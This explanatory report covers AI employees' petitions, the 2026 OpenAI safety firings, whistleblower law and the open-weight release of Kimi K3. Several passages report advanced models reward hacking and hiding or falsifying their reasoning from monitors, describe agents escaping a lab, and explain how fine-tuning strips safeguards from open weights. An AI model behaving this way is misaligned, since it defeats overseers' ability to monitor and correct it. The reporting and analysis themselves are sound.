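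A 28 July copy of the signature list for *Pacing the Frontier* also includes Saachi Jain, who two months later explained why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic about six weeks after signing. About 24% of the signers on that copy were anonymous, compared with roughly half in the early days of "We Will Not Be Divided". People probably find it easier to sign openly when their chief scientist has already done so and the letter doesn't oppose a deal their employer wants.

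### Whether the statement moved anyone

The July statement looks influential given what followed. On 12 September, less than seven weeks later, Amodei called on companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

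But some leaders already held these views. Amodei signed the statement himself. Nolan reports that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked tools for deliberately pacing AI's acceleration, nearly the same point the signers made in July. Almost half the signers worked for Anthropic. At that company, at least, employees were asking the government for something their leaders also wanted.

The case for employee influence is stronger at OpenAI and Google, whose chief executives were not the public face of the statement. By September, Altman already knew that his chief scientist, his chief research officer and at least 330 employees wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown. If he wanted to support one, this made agreeing with Amodei less risky inside the company. But the attack on Hugging Face could have pushed employees and executives in the same direction without either group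 influencing the other.

Schulman gave a different reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An OpenAI researcher might have suspected before July that people at Anthropic shared the same worries. Afterwards, they could see each other's names on the statement.

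This helps if leaders are willing to slow down when their rivals do. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even if its rivals slow down, so companies would also need verification and penalties. Schulman wanted them to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

The signers did not threaten to resign or refuse work, so they did not put pressure on their leaders the way OpenAI's staff had in 2023. The statement's most likely effect was to give leaders who already favoured a slowdown some evidence and political cover. Its request was to Washington, and Amodei was still asking for government help with coordination in September and for legislation in November.

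### Staff who think their best models are unsafe to release

Some employees have gone much further in private. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than those on sale. According to the report, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

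The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives rewards for those that pass a test, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

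Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People also debate whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would leave a few companies with sole control of the strongest systems.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, but the report doesn't name any of them in connection with these claims. That is a lot for one news story but a tiny part of two companies with thousands of staff, and some of the sources for the debate were outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean fifty or several hundred. Readers also can't tell how closely each source had worked with the models.

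However, people rarely attach their names to confidential test results, and some public evidence fits the staff's account. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, had written in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The report is good evidence that some informed staff have serious doubts, but poor evidence of how common those doubts are.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining to improve security. If this was the delay Amodei announced six days later, the company had already decided on it when the report appeared.

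### What separates successes from failures

The collective actions differ a good deal in what participants asked for and how much they got.

| Action | Main demand | Participants | Management's response | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a drone-imagery project | More than 3,000, including dozens of senior engineers | Did not renew the contract; adopted principles against AI weapons | Other companies continued the work; Google dropped its ban in 2025 |
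| Sit-ins at Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | About 50 people lost their jobs | Dismissals | The contract continued |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 at Google and over 100 at OpenAI | Altman promised the same red lines as Anthropic | Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon |
| Google letter, spring 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 580, including 20 directors and vice presidents | Signed the deal | The deal stands |
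| DeepMind union, from May 2026 | Military limits, an ethics body and a right of moral refusal | 98% of voting CWU members; about 1,200 staff in the proposed group | Refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks | Ballot still to come |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI | 1,324, including chief scientists and founders | Several leaders signed or later backed a slowdown | Wide agreement in principle, with no shared limit on speed |

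Six cases can't show statistically what works. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) started with 11,859 articles in American newspapers and found reports of 153 political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, from the late 1980s to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of these actions, and lawsuits made up 16%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, though this may partly reflect what newspapers chose to cover.

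Working conditions, including pay and job status, were the most common cause, at 28%. Palestine and opposition to war together accounted for 14%. In line with this pattern, about 4,500 Google workers signed a 2026 petition asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is more than seven times as many as signed the letter about classified work.

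Abdalla argues that successes such as Maven and the cancellation of Google's planned censored search engine for China have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more often against protesters and write contracts that they can't cancel in response to staff pressure. Once such a contract is in force, even a sympathetic executive may have no legal way out, so employees need to object before the company signs.

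The study also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in actions to judge 37 tactics. Raters saw four tactics at a time and picked the most and least impactful. A tactic's score was the share of times it was picked as most impactful minus the share of times it was picked as least impactful. If a rater saw a tactic eight times and picked it as most impactful four times and least impactful once, it scored 4/8 − 1/8, or 0.375.

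Tactics that the raters thought more effective also tended to be riskier, with a correlation of 0.58. Strikes and disruptions at work scored highest of the protest tactics for both effectiveness and risk. Raters thought resigning in protest had much more impact than leaving quietly and was only slightly riskier. Abdalla concludes that moderate activists would benefit from a more radical wing that made their demands look reasonable, but concedes that research on this is mixed. One study Abdalla cites found that violent radical wings brought more repression.

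These scores measure opinion, and only five people, all of whom had been activists, rated the full set. The study also did not record whether each of the 153 actions achieved its aim. It therefore shows that the people with experience of both strikes and petitions think strikes work better, but it can't establish that they do. Petitions are still among the tactics that employees use most.

The cases suggest that leaders have reason to give way when they expect staff anger to do more harm than losing the contract and any retaliation from the customer combined. In 2018 Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size, and the Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving. By the time Google signed its 2026 deal, the government had cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a security risk for refusing similar terms. Google's staff had to give the company a reason to refuse despite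 a much larger threat, and they had fewer signatures than in 2018.

The seniority of 20 directors and vice presidents did not make up the difference, and they could not stop the deal. A credible threat to leave might have been enough. OpenAI's staff made one in 2023, but Pichai could learn little from a signature on a letter about the Pentagon about whether the signer would resign.

### Changing a contract and changing what a company builds

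Maven also shows how little a successful protest may change outside the company. The Pentagon found other suppliers, so the protest did not prevent the military from using AI in this way. Employees can still reasonably value the result, because they no longer had to contribute to work they thought wrong.

Denying a customer a product is harder when many companies sell it. Lovely lists seven companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon for classified work in 2026, including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft. Suppose staff at each company had an independent 50% chance of persuading it to refuse. The chance that all seven would refuse is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. Even with a 90% chance at each company, all seven would refuse only about 48% of the time. A letter joining staff at two rivals was therefore a sensible idea, but two companies were not enough because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

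General-purpose models also make it harder for employees to withhold their work from the military. An engineer in 2018 could refuse to work on Maven because it was a separate project. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning today improves it for students, programmers and the Pentagon at once. DeepMind's organisers want a right of moral refusal, which would let that researcher decline to adapt Gemini for choosing targets, but the military would still benefit from the researcher's ordinary work.

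Research strikes are the only tactic in these disputes aimed directly at what a company builds. If enough skilled people took part, Gemini would improve more slowly for every customer. But a secret strike is less useful for bargaining, because managers who don't know about it may blame the slower progress on a failed experiment or a bad quarter, and won't think of offering concessions. So the union would have to announce the strike while hiding who was taking part, and Google could respond by moving work to other offices or to its AI systems.

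## Dismissals, secrecy agreements and legal protection for employees who warn

An employee who objects alone, or takes a warning outside the company, bears all the risk of annoying their employer, while someone who signs an open letter with a thousand colleagues shares that risk with them.

Employees who warn can lose their jobs, and usually a good deal of stock. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. For example, a hypothetical researcher whose $4 million grant vests evenly over four years would give up $2.5 million by leaving after eighteen months. Vested shares are safer, but employees of a private company often can't sell them without its permission.

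The company can also sue, either under the confidentiality agreements that staff normally sign or under trade secret law. US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An employee who talks to a newspaper, or who reports something dangerous but legal, can't rely on that exception.

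Finally, people who leave lose access to new evidence, such as test results, and the field moves so fast that their knowledge is out of date within months. The company can then answer their criticism by saying they haven't seen the latest safeguards.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity if he refused. The equity had already vested, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay he had earned. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the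 terms.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers objected that sweeping secrecy terms "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them either, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after that route had failed.

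Press coverage of Kokotajlo's case had changed one company's contracts within weeks. The letter was not binding, and its influence was slower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor had requested, cited the letter. The report noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider extending whistleblower protection beyond reports of illegal acts. A few months later, California passed SB 53, which includes a ban on contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks.

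### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave his warning as he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so the company could no longer threaten his job. He wrote about unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger took the greater risk in one respect, because he still worked at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

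People viewed Coxon's post more than 100 million times within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. However, the Hugging Face attack had already worried many people.

New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was considering several bills on AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon had joined Anthropic only in May, so he could tell the council about its practices that summer, but not after he left.

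### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three more people who worked on safety:

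- **Tomek Korbak** studied whether people can monitor models by reading their written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.
- **Mikita Balesni** tested models' alignment and took part in the same investigation. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.
- **Jasmine Wang** helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Her colleagues credit her with coining the term "pacing".

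OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published a reply addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in their own posts, they answered the reasons managers had given them and the rumours within the company.

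| Reason or rumour | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety groups and, by implication, leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. His work on commitments between companies required outside contact. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details. |
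| Wang opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| They leaked a story to The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor | They did not, and the story damaged their own efforts to limit such designs. |
| They were involved in sharing a board-level memo | Nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, and they think it rests on a mistake. |

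OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the misconduct to METR or the Hugging Face attack (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

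The two sides disagree most directly about METR. Korbak says OpenAI gave him only one reason for his dismissal, the way he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

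OpenAI hasn't disclosed the most important facts: which documents it meant, which rules the three broke and who received the information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate security interest in protecting it, even if the researchers meant well. It is also unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee examined the case.

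The researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's and so easier to disprove, which counts somewhat in their favour. Balesni invited the company to send the researchers its concerns in writing and predicted that it wouldn't. But OpenAI may have legal or security reasons for saying little, and the researchers chose which details to share. Wang's case also fits poorly with their claim that OpenAI was punishing people for outspokenness or outside collaboration, unless the email was a pretext, as Balesni says all the stated reasons were.

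Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what he reasonably took to be his job, especially if managers were still settling the rules. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

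Current OpenAI employees can't check that assurance against the evidence. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, but fear would be a natural reaction to seeing METR's main contact lose his job without a public explanation.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. The laws differ in who they protect, what those people may report, and who they may report it to.

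| Law | Who it covers | Which concerns count | Where to report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law (Labor Code section 1102.5) | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Government, law enforcement, or someone in the company with authority | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 and legal fees |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
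| New York's general law (Labor Law section 740) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
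| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | AI companies' employees; one version adds contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the federal government | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

Of these measures, only SB 53 is both already in force and written specifically for frontier AI, but its protection is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*). Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). SB 53 protects staff who handle such risks, which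 leaves out most engineers.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualified for protection. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included removing contractors. This could matter a lot, because a company may hire an outside contractor to test its model by attacking it before release.

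Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They have to update the whistleblower on the investigation each month and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. They need not share a report with a director accused in it. Such a channel could get a warning to a board that otherwise hears only from the chief executive, but the warning could take up to three months to arrive, which is too slow if the company trains and releases a model in less time.

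An employee also has to show that the report led to the punishment. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes this easier for the employees it covers. If the employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But a child-safety complaint about a chatbot probably wouldn't meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

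New York's RAISE Act puts safety duties on frontier developers but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general employment law. That law is unusually broad. It protects people who report a serious danger, even if no one has broken a rule, or who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. The RAISE Act adds to this protection indirectly, because employees can also report breaches of the act.

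The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. European law also allows employees to go public if the authorities fail to respond in time or the public faces imminent danger. Member states must put the burden on employers to justify their treatment of a whistleblower. These rules offer little practical help to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives these protections their best chance of reaching a vote. The act would protect employees who reasonably believe there is a danger, even if they are wrong. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration,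 where the public might never hear of it. US law has used the "substantial and specific danger" test for government employees for decades, and courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe.

Congress could also weaken the protection employees have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Its effect on whistleblowers would depend on whether the final wording overrode SB 53's employment rules and what federal protections replaced them.

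### A reckless but lawful training run

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans to start a large training run while the system that monitors its agents is broken. A researcher who prepares training data thinks the agents could escape and attack other companies' computers. No law forbids the run, and the company's published safety framework doesn't require working monitors. The researcher asks a manager to stop the run, and the company fires them.

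California's general law doesn't protect the researcher, because they haven't reported a violation. SB 53 doesn't either, because preparing data is not a safety role. SB 53 would protect the colleague in charge of safety testing if they made the same complaint and reasonably believed the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold. A warning about something like the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage, might not qualify.

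In the company's New York office, the same researcher would have a good case if they told a supervisor about the danger or refused to prepare the data, provided the danger was substantial and specific enough. New York normally expects employees to raise the problem with their employer before going to a public body, though it makes exceptions for emergencies. If Congress passed the federal bill, the San Francisco researcher could get similar protection for the complaint. They would need to describe a particular fault and its possible effects, since a general fear of superintelligence would probably be too vague.

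European rules protect reports of breaches, so an employee in Paris who warned about a fully lawful training run would seem to fall outside them. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a run this reckless might be illegal if the company meant to sell the model in Europe. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, but doesn't have to be right.

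The California researcher would be in a much stronger position if the company's framework had promised working monitors. Starting without them could then violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. California's general law would then protect the researcher who prepares data too, because they would be reporting a suspected violation. Vague frameworks therefore weaken employees as well as regulators, because employees have fewer violations to report when a company has made few commitments.

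California law would probably not protect the researcher if they sent the plans to METR or a journalist instead. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, explained after the OpenAI dismissals that the state protects disclosures inside a company or to the government, but not to private groups or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

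None of these laws would let the researcher stop the run. They mainly offer compensation or court-ordered reinstatement after a company has punished someone. An official who received the report might have no power over a lawful run, and the run could finish before a court heard the case.

### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality, since leaked details could help thieves or less careful developers. An employee who shares such details with a trustworthy group also relies on that group's security. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", which is reasonable as a general principle, whatever happened in these cases.

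Secrecy can help safety work too. Researchers may admit faults in their own tests more readily if they don't expect to read about them in the news. The dismissed researchers complained that The Information's story had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Outside evaluators also depend on companies to show them confidential material, and a leak gives a reluctant company an excuse to show them less.

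Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing general information about a model's risks but disclosing particular vulnerabilities more carefully, starting with the people who can fix them. They also think companies could give commercially sensitive information to governments at little risk, as long as officials keep it secure. By the same reasoning, an employee should be able to tell the public that a company trains models without working monitors, but should tell only officials how to get past its defences.

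A researcher in California can warn the state's attorney general about catastrophic risk, but the office would need people who can judge a technical claim about a training run and act on it within days.

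## What publishing a model's weights hands over and what it does not

Employees can press a company to change how it trains or sells a model, but they can't legally take a copy of the model and run it differently. Anyone with enough computing power can do that once the company publishes the weights. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the release shows fairly clearly which powers outsiders gain and which the developer keeps.

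### From a service to a download

Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. For the eleven days in between, K3 was in practice a closed model. Moonshot could log what people asked it, block a request, close an account, or correct a fault for everyone at once.

The release was 96 files totaling 1,561 gigabytes. According to Runpod, a company that rents out computers, someone with a fast connection can copy the files in 20 to 60 minutes and then load the model in about another half hour.

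| Power over K3 | Before 27 July | After 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| See what people use it for | Moonshot | Whoever runs each copy |
| Refuse a user or a request | Moonshot | Whoever runs each copy |
| Change how it behaves | Moonshot | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Fix a fault in every copy | Moonshot | Nobody |
| Withdraw it | Moonshot | Nobody |
| Decide what its successor learns, and when that comes out | Moonshot | Moonshot |

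Someone who runs their own copy needs no account with Moonshot, and Moonshot gets no record of what they do. A hospital may want this so that patients' records never leave its own computers, but the same privacy suits a fraudster. Outsiders can also examine the weights and test the model as much as they like. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this helps more people find and fix a model's faults, but also exploit them.

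Most users never handle the weights themselves, because other companies run the model for them. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release. Each provider can set its own rules about what customers may do.

Publishing a model's weights also hands over control of its safeguards. A closed model usually has refusals that the developer trained into the weights and separate programs around it, such as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Someone who runs a copy can leave out the separate programs. The refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such training takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

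People also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when users fine-tuned a model for harmless purposes. Standard tests often failed to reveal the change.

### What the developer keeps

Moonshot chose what K3 learned from, what behaviour its training rewarded and when it came out, and it kept control of those choices for the next model. While preparing K3.1 Pro that autumn, it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Someone who disliked that choice could retrain their own copy, but Moonshot didn't have to take their objections into account.

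Outsiders with enough money can gain more control. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, built a model on the weights of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the base. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much computing power as Moonshot had, and it decided what the model learned in that part of the training. This gave Cursor real control over development, but it required paying for a great deal of computing power as well as downloading the weights.

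For people without the computers and data to train a frontier model, open release gives much more control over the use of AI than over its development. They can keep K3 forever, but they can't turn it into next year's frontier model.

Moonshot also kept legal control over some uses of K3. Its licence lets most users run and modify the model freely, but a business that sells access to models must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Licences are much more effective against identifiable cloud companies than against anonymous criminals, whom they do little to stop.

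### Who can afford to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. An H200, a common accelerator (a chip designed for AI calculations), has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s would hold the weights but leave almost no room for the working memory the model needs while answering.

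The actual files are bigger because Moonshot stored only part of the model at 4 bits. K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means most of its parameters sit in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each word or piece of a word. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the number of parameters in use at any moment at 104 billion, less than 4% of the total. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next word may need different experts. The experts are stored at 4 bits and most of the rest at 16 bits, which averages about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the weights alone need twelve H200s.

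Accelerators usually come eight to a server, and the model also needs working memory. The H200 set-up therefore uses two servers in *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, free software for running models.

| Hardware | Total memory | Can it run K3 as released? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | No |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | No |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | No, about 25 GB short |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes |
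| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Yes |

Runpod rents a server with eight B300s for $71.92 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. Hyperstack, another rental company, charges $64 an hour for 32 of the older H100s. One B300 server is enough for testing or a small team. Runpod reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for a busy service, which would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's price per accelerator.

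Most people would do better to buy access from a host than to rent a server. K3's usual price is $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, so the $71.92 that rents a server for an hour would buy about 4.8 million tokens. If we ignore the smaller charge for input, a rented server would have to produce more than 1,300 tokens every second to be worth its price.

A university department or a medium-sized company can run its own copy of K3, and one person can rent a server for eight hours for about $575. Home computers are far too weak to run it. Outsiders are already reducing the hardware needed. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the model further so that it fits on eight H200s, though this sort of compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's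 performance within a year. High hardware costs delay ordinary users' access to an ability, but they are little obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Even renting a server for a full year costs less than 0.5 per cent of the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. The gap was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

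Figures for release day understate how far behind open models are on average, because the gap grows until the next release. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If nobody had published better weights in the meantime, the gap would have grown from 95 days to 195 before dropping to 64, with an average of about 145 over those 100 days.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch AI average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

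Other measurements cover particular abilities or models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model on a combined measure, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at cybersecurity.

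| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
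| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to six months in general ability and somewhat longer in hacking. UK AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests and a narrower one later, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly. These results don't justify saying that open-weight models are steadily catching up or falling behind.

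Most of these numbers probably understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

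Safeguards on closed models can also make the gap look smaller than it is. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Moonshot scored K3 at 42 and Claude Fable 5 at 35. But Fable 5's safeguards made it fall back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot concedes may have lowered its score.

A model that is a few months behind can still do a lot. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding jobs that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but which they say nobody used for economically valuable work.

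### What distillation contributes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets examples of good work without repeating all the expensive trial and error that produced them. A closed model's owner therefore also hands over a little of the benefit of that trial and error with each answer it sells.

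In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it partly makes up for Chinese developers' shortage of advanced chips and lets them come within a few months of the American frontier, but not equal or pass it. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in this explanation.

K3 offers some indirect evidence. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder argues that K3's uneven results support the charge. Moonshot's figures put K3 close to the best closed models on many tests of coding and office work, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained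 on their answers would have had fewer examples to learn from. K3 could also be weaker at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into it.

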